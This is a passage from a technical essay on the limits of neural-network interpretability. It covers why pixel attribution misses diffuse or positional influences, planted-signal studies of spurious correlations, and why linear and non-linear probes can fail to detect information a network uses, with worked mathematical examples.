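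Their claim that an absent patch is invisible to any method that examines only the test image seems too strong, because the corner pixels are still in the image and a method can score them. Suppose the square adds 3 to the network's score for "sheep". The empty corner then contributes 0 relative to a baseline without the square and −3 relative to a baseline with it. If a method averages over training images as baselines, many of them will contain the square, so the corner should get a negative score. Grad-CAM has no baseline and shows only positive contributions, so it was badly suited to finding this absence. Still, an auditor who didn't know about the square would have to notice the negative scores in an empty corner and guess what was missing.

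### Position, from the edges of the image

A convolutional network, long used for images, applies the same small filter at every location, so in principle it should respond to an object the same way wherever the object is. At the border, the filter extends past the image, and designers usually fill the gap with zeros (zero padding), which allow the network to detect where the border is.

If a row of five white pixels, each with the value 1, has a zero added at either end, a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours outputs 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. Applying the same filter again, with the same zeros at the ends, gives 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. Although the original pixels are identical, the outputs now vary with distance from the nearest edge. Each further layer extends this effect further from the edges, and if the filter weights the two neighbours differently, the outputs can also differ between left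 and right.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, trained a small readout on the internal activity of standard image classifiers and found that it could predict location, though much less well without padding. The readout was a kind of probe, so its success didn't show that the classifiers used the information. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks can use location by learning filters that respond only at particular absolute locations, even far from the border.

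Pixel attribution can't record position information that comes from padding, because the padding isn't part of the image. Scoring the padding too wouldn't help Integrated Gradients, which would give it a score of zero because it is zero in every input and every baseline. If a network calls something a ceiling lamp partly because it is near the top of the picture, attribution will credit the lamp's pixels without separating the effect of their location from that of their colour and shape. Moving the lamp would reveal the influence of its location.

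Many newer image models are transformers, which usually add an explicit position code to each patch of the image. Padding matters less in these models, but the position code isn't a pixel either.

### The layout of a prompt

Prompt formatting can similarly affect a language model's output. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capitalisation, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its content, without changing what the prompt asked. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats on the same task. The sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions.

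Attribution can score a colon or a line break, since each is a token, but a prompt format such as "labels in capitals, separated by dashes" is a pattern across dozens of tokens. Deleting one colon doesn't test the effect of replacing every colon with a dash. The two formats may also break into different tokens, so there is no common list on which to compare them. Attribution also explains one answer at a time, while the effect of a format may only be obvious in the accuracy over hundreds of questions.

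More recent work suggests that the accuracy figures overstated the problem. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including ones from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong if its wording is unexpected. When another language model judged the answers, the results varied much less between templates. A prompt's wording and layout are still influential if they change how a model phrases its answer, but that is much less alarming than changing whether the answer is right.

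### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

These four cases show how attribution can miss an influence, but not how often it does so in practice. Researchers measure this by planting a signal, confirming that the network uses it and checking whether the method finds it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this approach with spurious signals, which predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task.

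The experiments used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, the training images of one class carried one of three added signals: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the images of children before puberty.

Training on such images doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on the signal, so Adebayo and colleagues measured that reliance directly. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network didn't assign to the affected class, then added the signal. The spurious score is the proportion of these images that switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. This counterfactual test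 establishes influence without using any of the methods under examination.

They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and Guided Backpropagation (which keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network). To compare heatmaps they used a standard index of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Three measures used this index:

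- The known-signal measure compares a spurious network's heatmap, for an image with the signal, with an ideal map that marks only the signal. High values are good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal network for images without the signal. A high value means that an inspector who has never seen the signal would have no reason for suspicion.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' heatmaps for images with the signal. A high value means that the normal network looks as if it relies on the signal too.

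For the hand X-rays, the known-signal and cause-for-concern measures came out as follows.

| Method | Tag, known signal | Blur, known signal | Tag, cause for concern | Blur, cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

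The methods highlighted the tag fairly well and the blurred background badly. The same was true for knee X-rays and dog photographs, with no method scoring above 0.35 for blur. The exact blur numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the appendix also lists values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on the hand X-rays, with no explanation of the difference.

Even for the tag, a bright spot on the heatmap is poor evidence that the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the ideal map with heatmaps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, and found similarities between 0.41 and 0.81 across the three tasks. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better on normal networks (0.76) than on spurious ones (0.71). The methods may simply be responding to a crisp, high-contrast object.

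The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nothing in the heatmaps of clean images would alert an inspector. Yet most of the cause-for-concern values are low, which on their scale means the heatmaps of normal and spurious networks looked different. This difference may be no greater than that between any two separately trained networks, and comparing pairs of normal networks would have helped settle this.

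### When the list consists of concepts or training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested methods that don't score pixels. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), an analyst collects images that show some concept and trains a linear probe to tell them from other images. TCAV then measures how the score for a class changes when the activations move in the direction the probe found. For the hand X-rays, the concepts included the joints and bones a radiologist inspects.

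TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the list of concepts to test. If the analyst left them out, the scores for the other concepts didn't indicate a problem. TCAV had trouble detecting blur even when the analyst tested for it.

Generating the list of concepts automatically didn't solve the problem either. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and uses those as candidate concepts. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. Blur isn't an object with an outline, so segmentation probably can't isolate it.

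Another approach ranks the training images by their influence on a given prediction. When the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it for spurious networks than for others. This held for all three signals, including blur. But the analyst had to pick a test image with the signal and then notice what the top-ranked images shared. A common quality check for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images that come from the correct class. That share was higher for spurious networks, so the check could give an analyst false confidence.

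To test whether people could use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the output of a dog-breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some TCAV scores, some influential training images and some only the predictions. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals.

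Without the warning, the median rating of the spurious classifier was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues didn't count any of these ratings as a conclusive rejection. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for heatmaps and training images. So the group that clearly rejected the classifier was the one that knew there might be a spurious signal and had a method that tested for it by name.

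### Making sure which features matter

A planted signal is a useful test only if researchers know what the network learned from it. The spurious score shows that adding a tag changes the prediction, but a spurious network may also use legitimate features such as bone. If it does, scoring a method against an ideal map that marks only the tag penalises the method for correctly highlighting them.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) reduced this ambiguity by also changing the labels. They reassigned them so that the original content of the images no longer predicted them, then added a manipulation, such as a watermark or blur, that did. If the new labels are assigned at random, with equal probability, to two classes, no rule based on the original content has an expected accuracy above 50% on new images, so a network that classifies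 nearly all of them correctly must be using the manipulation.

They could then check what share of the attribution landed on the manipulated region and compare it with chance. If a watermark covers 10% of the picture, random scores would put about 10% of the attribution on it, so a method needs to do clearly better. Zhou and colleagues found several deficiencies in the methods they tested. Adebayo and colleagues regard the results as consistent with their own, and summarise them as showing that attribution is ineffective for signals that aren't visible as distinct objects.

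Changing the labels guarantees that the network uses the manipulation, but doesn't show which part it uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that a network trained to recognise squares might use the whole square, its straight sides or just its corners. In one test, they designed a dataset in which objects in the centre and at the edge of the image both mattered, but a trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly gave the central objects no credit would have failed an evaluation based on the design of the data.

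Zhang and colleagues therefore skipped training and set the network's weights by hand. Their main network identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. It is built from ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero. For whole numbers $x$, the expression

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ then gives a unit $I_N$ that responds only to the number $N$. A colour consists of a red, a green and a blue value, so the network detects a particular colour by computing

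$$C = \text{ReLU}(I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$$

which is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The result has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and its designers know exactly how much every pixel matters.

They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) with recall (the share of the relevant area that the attribution covers), and set a pass mark of 0.5.

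- Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey with all three values at 20. It failed with the usual black baseline, only slightly darker. Presumably the background pixels then differed from the baseline and picked up credit.
- LIME, which switches regions of the image on and off, passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into regions.
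- DeepSHAP, a Shapley method for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often couldn't tell whether they raised or lowered the output.
- Grad-CAM passed for the pixels that raised the output, which are the only ones it tries to find.

Attribution mostly does well in these tests if someone chooses the right settings, which is easier when the answer is known. But counting orange pixels is a favourable case, because the count divides into equal shares per pixel. A hand-built network that detected blur would be a harder test, partly because it would be difficult to decide how much credit each pixel should get. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones.

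The same set-up exposed a problem with a common way of ranking methods, which is to insert or delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how the output changes. Zhang and colleagues made one version of the network respond unpredictably to colours outside its design, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. For that version, the insertion test's ranking of methods had a correlation of only 0.02 with the true ranking, compared with 0.42 for the version without the unpredictable responses. The deletion test's correlation was 0.47 with these responses and 0.61 without them.

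### Information that people can't see in a heatmap

Later in 2022, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, replied directly to Adebayo and colleagues. It argues that the three reliability measures are hard to interpret and that they can't be compared between types of explanation, because each type uses its own similarity index.

Cardozo and colleagues tested the measures on two sets of artificial heatmaps, one ideal and one pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. The other two measures also barely separated them. This is a good reason to use the measures with a baseline, though the problem may not affect the original numbers. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.001 between random images, so the near-perfect score for noise probably depends on how Cardozo and colleagues generated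 and scaled their heatmaps.

Their alternative is to test whether a classifier can identify spurious networks from their explanations. For each of three signals, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

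The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were as good as possible, its average error in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if spurious and normal networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Real classifiers rarely got close enough to this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues settled for accuracy. On this score, ideal heatmaps got 0.82 and noise got 0.51.

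Real methods did well in tests by Cardozo and colleagues. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on the dSprites dataset and between 0.99 and 1.00 on 3dshapes. Across both datasets, influential training examples scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and a concept method between 0.57 and 0.74. The tests didn't include blur, but one of the signals was faint noise over the whole image, which is just as diffuse. Integrated Gradients scored lowest on this signal on dSprites, at 0.72, but still reached 0.99 on 3dshapes, so an influence that no single pixel carries can evidently leave traces in the pixel scores.

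Most surprisingly, on 3dshapes the classifier could still identify spurious networks at least 98% of the time from heatmaps of images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use. The "ideal" heatmaps for such images were identical for both kinds of network, so the classifier could not have used them to tell the networks apart. Training on contaminated data seems to change how a network processes all its inputs, and the classifier may have detected this side effect without locating the signal.

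The reply establishes only a limited result, because its classifier learned from 140 labeled networks, half of which relied on the signal it was supposed to detect. An auditor usually has one network and doesn't know what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues are right that the explanations contain information about spurious signals, but that doesn't contradict the finding that people can't use this information when they don't know the signal. Both groups' results could be true if the heatmaps differ in a subtle way nobody has learned to read.

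### Sorting heatmaps by the thousand

Comparing many heatmaps can reveal patterns that no single heatmap shows. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), introduced in 2019, groups a network's heatmaps by similarity, and a person then inspects each group. In one example, half of the images of the digit 0 were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy sorted the heatmaps for 0 into two clusters, one where the network relied on colour and one where it relied on shape.

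In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) explain why clustering the attribution scores of a deeper layer might help with diffuse influences. If a network uses both background texture and an overall colour cast, the two occupy the same pixels, so a person looking at heatmaps can't separate them. Deeper layers may process them in different places, so clustering scores from those layers can separate images that the network handles differently.

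The tests were demanding, and most of the signals were properties rather than compact objects, such as the brightness of the background, the opacity of a watermark, the colour cast that different hospitals give to tissue slides, the size of an ovarian follicle, and a person's gender in a task about hair colour. In most of the datasets, the signal matched the label in 98% of the images of at least one class. Some combinations of signal and label appeared in only 8 of the 800 training images.

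Delzer and Bender report that, under these conditions, SpRAy struggled with complex signals and severe imbalance. Gender was particularly hard because it shows in many small features, such as hairstyle, eyebrows and make-up, and the heatmaps didn't fall into clear clusters. This also makes networks harder to correct, because several popular correction methods require labels showing which training images contain the signal, and SpRAy is one of the few alternatives to producing them by hand. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which worked most consistently in their comparison of correction methods, doesn't need those labels. It alters images until the network's decision changes, and a teacher, in practice a human expert, judges whether the alteration should have mattered.

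## Why a probe can fail on information the network uses

Attribution divides credit among pixels or words, so it gives no score to a property such as blur. A probe can test for such properties, but probes also miss influential inputs, for largely different reasons.

A property can play a causal role in a network even if a linear probe at one layer cannot decode it. In some networks, even the best probe anyone could build would fail to decode such a property. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), which measures decodability by the accuracy of a linear probe at one layer, expresses the common but mistaken assumption that decodability is necessary for a causal role. It also says that decodability is not sufficient, which few researchers would dispute.

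### Training a probe and comparing it with a control task

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the activations at one layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained the probe on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, in which every word has one of 45 grammatical labels, and tested it on other sentences.

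A linear probe predicted parts of speech from ELMo's activations with 97.2% accuracy, but this doesn't show that ELMo had learned any grammar. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word from its activations could memorise the word's usual label.

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

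| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also memorises most of the random labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer has slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

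Control tasks guard against false positives but not false negatives, and they can cause false negatives if someone reads low selectivity as a sign that the property is absent. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, probed a network that judges how one sentence follows from another. For pairs of words such as "every" and "no", selectivity was close to zero. There are so few possible pairs that a probe can memorise random labels for all of them, so the low selectivity was due to the vocabulary rather than the network. Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that a network does not encode a property. There are at least four reasons a probe can fail on a property the network uses.

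### Nobody chose the property as a label

A probe can't find a property that nobody labeled, and it may also miss one whose label is only nearly right. This happened with OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the contents of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried different labels. Instead of the colour of each disc, they asked whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). At the best layer for each probe, the accuracies were:

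- 75.0% for a linear probe for black, white or empty;
- 98.7% for a non-linear probe for black, white or empty;
- 99.6% for a linear probe for mine, yours or empty.

The 75% accuracy probably reflects almost no knowledge of colour. Averaged over a whole game, roughly 46% of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 73% of the time.

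Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses this information. They pushed its activations in the direction that the probe had found for "mine" or "yours" and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors per test case without the push and 0.1 with it. So ownership had been influencing the moves in a form that a linear probe could read, but the earlier linear probes were trained on the wrong labels.

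Reversing a probe's prediction, so that known properties predict the activations, can help reveal a missing label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) does this for a speech model, using properties that include phonetics, syntax and the speaker's identity. If these leave much of the activity unexplained, the set may be missing a property. However, the paper warns that its results depend on the chosen properties and that its linear method may overlook non-linear relationships. A large unexplained remainder could therefore come from a missing property or from a non-linear relationship with a property already in the set, and it doesn't identify which property is missing.

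### The property is in a form the probe cannot read

Colour and ownership in Othello differ only by whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so a probe that gets colour from ownership has to reverse its answer on every second move. This is the exclusive-or function (XOR), the opposite of XNOR, so $a$ XOR $b$ is 1 only if the two bits differ.

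Suppose a layer's activations are simply $(a, b)$, with all four combinations equally common, and a researcher trains a linear probe for $a$ XOR $b$. The probe computes $s(a, b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and compares the result with a cut-off. Whatever the weights,

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

because both sides equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$. A perfect probe would need both scores on the left to fall below the cut-off and both scores on the right to lie above it, so no perfect linear probe exists.

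Standard training does worse than that. Neither bit alone is correlated with the answer, so the best fit gives both a weight of zero, and the probe assigns a probability of 0.5 to every case. It is at chance. (Someone who chose the weights by hand could get three of the four cases right, for example by answering 1 whenever $a + b$ is above 0.5. But the usual training methods minimise the error in the predicted probabilities, and they don't find this rule.)

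The next layer can nevertheless compute the property with the same two hidden units as the XNOR network:

$$a \text{ XOR } b = \text{ReLU}(a - b) + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$$

A linear probe on those two units would be right every time. The probe's failure one layer earlier correctly shows that the network hasn't computed the XOR yet, but it doesn't show that the network never uses it.

Trained networks also store information in formats that linear probes fail to decode. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols, chosen from 30, and then repeat them in order. A GRU is a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and stores all its memory in a single list of numbers. Even GRUs with only 48 or 64 numbers in that list repeated at least 95% of sequences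 perfectly.

In the largest GRUs, each position in the sequence had its own set of directions in the memory, so a linear method could find and replace the symbol stored for that position. The same method almost never worked in the two smallest GRUs, which used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and recorded its position by the magnitude along that direction.

The number 0.735 similarly stores 7, 3 and 5 at different scales. No single cut-off can test whether the second digit is 3, because it is 3 in both 0.135 and 0.735 but not in 0.545, which lies between them. A reader can find the first digit, subtract it and move on to the next. The small GRUs do much the same, since each symbol they output returns as an input and removes the largest remaining layer of the memory. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

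Linear probes and a more flexible probe with a hidden layer failed to decode the whole sequence from the 64-number memory. A probe designed to peel off one symbol at a time was 98% accurate. A large enough general-purpose probe could in principle learn to do the same, but the ones that Csordás and colleagues trained did not.

To check that the networks use this format, Csordás and colleagues replaced one symbol in the memory with another, scaled for its position. In networks whose memory holds 64 numbers, this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time, compared with 21% when they fixed the scaling terms instead of learning them. But the same edit also worked at least 90% of the time in the larger networks that had linear representations, so its success alone doesn't show which format a network uses. They didn't test transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and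 don't know whether onion representations are useful on realistic tasks.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another sequence task. Linear probes recovered the symbol at each position almost perfectly in simple recurrent networks, but less accurately at some positions in GRUs and the related LSTMs. The lower accuracy is consistent with onion representations but could have other causes.

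Many interpretability methods assume that networks represent features as directions in their activations, a claim known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version, which covers every feature, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B arrange the numbers in addition problems along a spiral.

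A linear probe can still read some information from these shapes. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a probe could identify the day, because a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. If the probe had only the circle to work from, it would fail on a property that alternates around it, such as whether the day's number is odd or even. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linearity make sense only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. In the Othello network, for example, "mine" is linear but "black" isn't.

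### The property is elsewhere in the network

A transformer keeps separate activations for each token at each layer, and information can move from earlier tokens to later ones. An input's influence on the output must pass through every layer, but it doesn't have to pass through the token position that a researcher probes.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports results from linear probes trained to recover nearby tokens from the activations at a given token in Llama-2-7b, an open language model. At the last token of a subject's name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes became worse at recovering both that token and the ones before it. This did not happen at other tokens. The paper interprets the effect as a trace of the network combining several tokens into a single vocabulary item. The word "Star" presumably still affects what the model says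 about the film, but a probe may fail to recover it at "Wars" because the activations there may represent only the film as a whole.

A small design choice can change where information ends up in a network. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared two versions of an image classifier. One version reads its answer from an extra token that belongs to no part of the image. Probes for the image's class did very poorly on this version's individual image tokens, because the extra token gathers the relevant information. The other version averages all its tokens to get its answer, and the tokens were largely interchangeable in its later layers. Someone who probed the same image patch in both networks could wrongly conclude that only one of them had recognised the object.

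The usual precaution is to probe many places. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a separate linear probe for every layer at each of several positions at the end of the prompt, selects the best one and tests it once on new data. This makes probing less likely to miss information, but each probe still uses only one position. If $a$ is available only at one token and $b$ only at another, no probe on a single token can recover $a$ XOR $b$, however flexible it is.

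The network may not need the property at the layer being probed. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of an Othello game, OthelloGPT often predicted the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where their probes recovered the whole board. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice when few squares are empty. But editing the board in these late positions changed the predicted moves as expected, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network was still using the board.

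### The property has merged with other inputs

A probe can also fail because the network has combined an input with others and kept only the result. Let $b_1, \dots, b_n$ be independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and suppose the network passes on only their sum $S$. Flipping any one bit changes $S$ by 1, so if the network outputs $S$, all the bits are equally influential.

Now consider a probe that has to recover $b_1$ from $S$. If the sum is $s$, then $s$ of the $n$ bits are 1, and $b_1$ is as likely as any other bit to be among them:

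$$P(b_1 = 1 \mid S = s) = \frac{s}{n}$$

The best possible probe answers 1 if $s$ is more than half of $n$, answers 0 if it is less, and guesses if it is exactly half. For $n = 2$, the sum is 0 or 2 half the time, which reveals both bits. The other half of the time it is 1, and the probe has to guess. Its accuracy is therefore $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 75\%$. For any even $n$, the accuracy is

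$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2}$$

which is about 62% for 10 bits, 54% for 100 and 50.4% for 10,000. A more powerful probe can't improve on these figures, because the missing information isn't in the activations. In practice a probe may not even reach them, since the trace of one bit is faint compared with the variation from all the others.

XOR is a more extreme example. Suppose a layer contains only the value of $a$ XOR $b$. Flipping $a$ always flips that value, so $a$ has as much influence on it as an input can have. But the value is equally likely to be 1 whether $a$ is 0 or 1, so the best possible probe for $a$ is right exactly half the time.

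A probe can fail on an influential input even though, as argued earlier, such an input must change the activations at every layer. That argument compares two runs that differ in a single bit, whereas the probe is given examples in which all the bits vary.

Merging doesn't always destroy information. The memory of a small GRU is also a sum, but it adds the symbols at different scales, so they can still be recovered, just as the digits 7, 3 and 5 can be read from 0.7 + 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.735. Adding the same digits at one scale gives 15, and they can't be recovered from that total. Averaging the tokens of an image classifier is closer to adding at one scale. Human vision seems to do something similar when it merges several cues into one estimate.

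Attribution can identify inputs that a probe can't recover because the network has merged them. When a network sums bits, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives every bit with the value 1 a score of 1. Applied to the internal units, though, it may not show which inputs were merged. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 2 using two internal units, one holding $3 + 4$ and the other $5 + 2$. Integrated Gradients gives both units a score of 7, so the scores don't show which numbers each unit adds.

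### Why a stronger probe doesn't settle the matter

When a linear probe fails, a more flexible one can help only if the layer encodes the information non-linearly. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains a linear and a non-linear probe at each layer of a language model and compares them to infer whether the layer encodes a property linearly or non-linearly. A more flexible probe doesn't help if nobody thought to label the property, if the information is at a different token, or if the probe would have to recover separate terms from their sum.

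Even when a flexible probe succeeds, it may have learned to compute the property on its own. Given the activations $(a, b)$, a probe with two hidden units can compute $a$ XOR $b$ perfectly. It would do equally well on a network that outputs $a$ and ignores $b$, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether the network computes the XOR. A control task doesn't help, because with only four possible activations the same probe can learn any random labelling, and its selectivity is zero for both networks. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input.

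Adding interventions doesn't automatically solve this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied methods that translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, then swap values between inputs to test whether the network behaves as the algorithm would. Researchers usually restrict the translation to linear functions. The paper proves that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm.

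They confirmed this on language models with random, untrained weights, using a task in which the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Their non-linear translations matched the algorithm in 100% of the swaps, even though an untrained model can't do the task. The flexible translation was performing the computation that the experiment was supposed to find in the network.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the translation should be. But they found that the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, which suggests measuring how hard a property is to extract instead of whether it can be extracted. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Voita and Titov that measures this difficulty by scoring a probe on both accuracy and complexity. They also recommend comparing the result with a probe on randomly initialised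 activations. These are sensible ways to rule out false alarms, but a network could still rely on something that is hard for a probe to extract.

The GRU experiments suggest that designing a probe around a specific hypothesis about how the network stores information is better than simply making the probe larger. Csordás and colleagues noticed that the small networks gradually admitted less of each new symbol into memory, guessed from this how the memory worked, and built a probe and an edit for that format. Such a probe has less freedom to learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, but someone has to come up with the hypothesis first.

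### Decodable information with no effect

Probes can make the opposite error even when the format is as simple as possible. Geiger and colleagues give an example with three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, each from 0 to 9. The network has three internal units:

$$h_1 = i + j, \qquad h_2 = i + j + k, \qquad h_3 = k$$

The output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$, so it depends only on $h_2$. A probe on $h_1$ recovers $i + j$ perfectly because $h_1 = i + j$, but replacing $h_1$ with any other number leaves the output unchanged. The inputs $i$ and $j$ affect the output only through $h_2$.

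A probe on $h_2$ makes the opposite error: it misses information that the network uses. If all the numbers are equally likely, the best possible probe recovers $i + j$ from $h_2$ only 19% of the time, because $h_2$ combines $i + j$ with $k$. Someone who used probe accuracy to find where the network uses $i + j$ would choose the unit that has no effect and reject $h_2$, which determines the output.

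*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) looks for the same gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, using a probe that distinguishes true from false statements. It breaks the probe down into features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features. It ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour is to them. The two rankings overlap by only about 12%.

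They then removed equal numbers of features of different kinds. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's prediction. This is one probe on one model, and the 6% suggests that the probe-only features had some effect on the output. Still, most of what made the probe accurate had little effect on the model's output.

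## Features that are computed reliably but represented weakly

Methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), clustering and sparse autoencoders search a network's activations for structure without the labels that probes use. They therefore need another criterion for what to look for, and most favour features that account for much of the variance in activations across inputs. They can easily miss a feature that changes the activations only slightly, even if that feature decides the output.

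### The share of variance that a feature explains

PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance, and so on. To measure how visible a given feature is to such a method, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, turned the usual probe around and used the feature to predict the activations. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for input $x$ and $z(x)$ the value of the feature, both shifted to average zero, and let $W$ be the weights of the best linear prediction. The share of variance that the feature explains is

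$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - W z(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x)\rVert^2}$$

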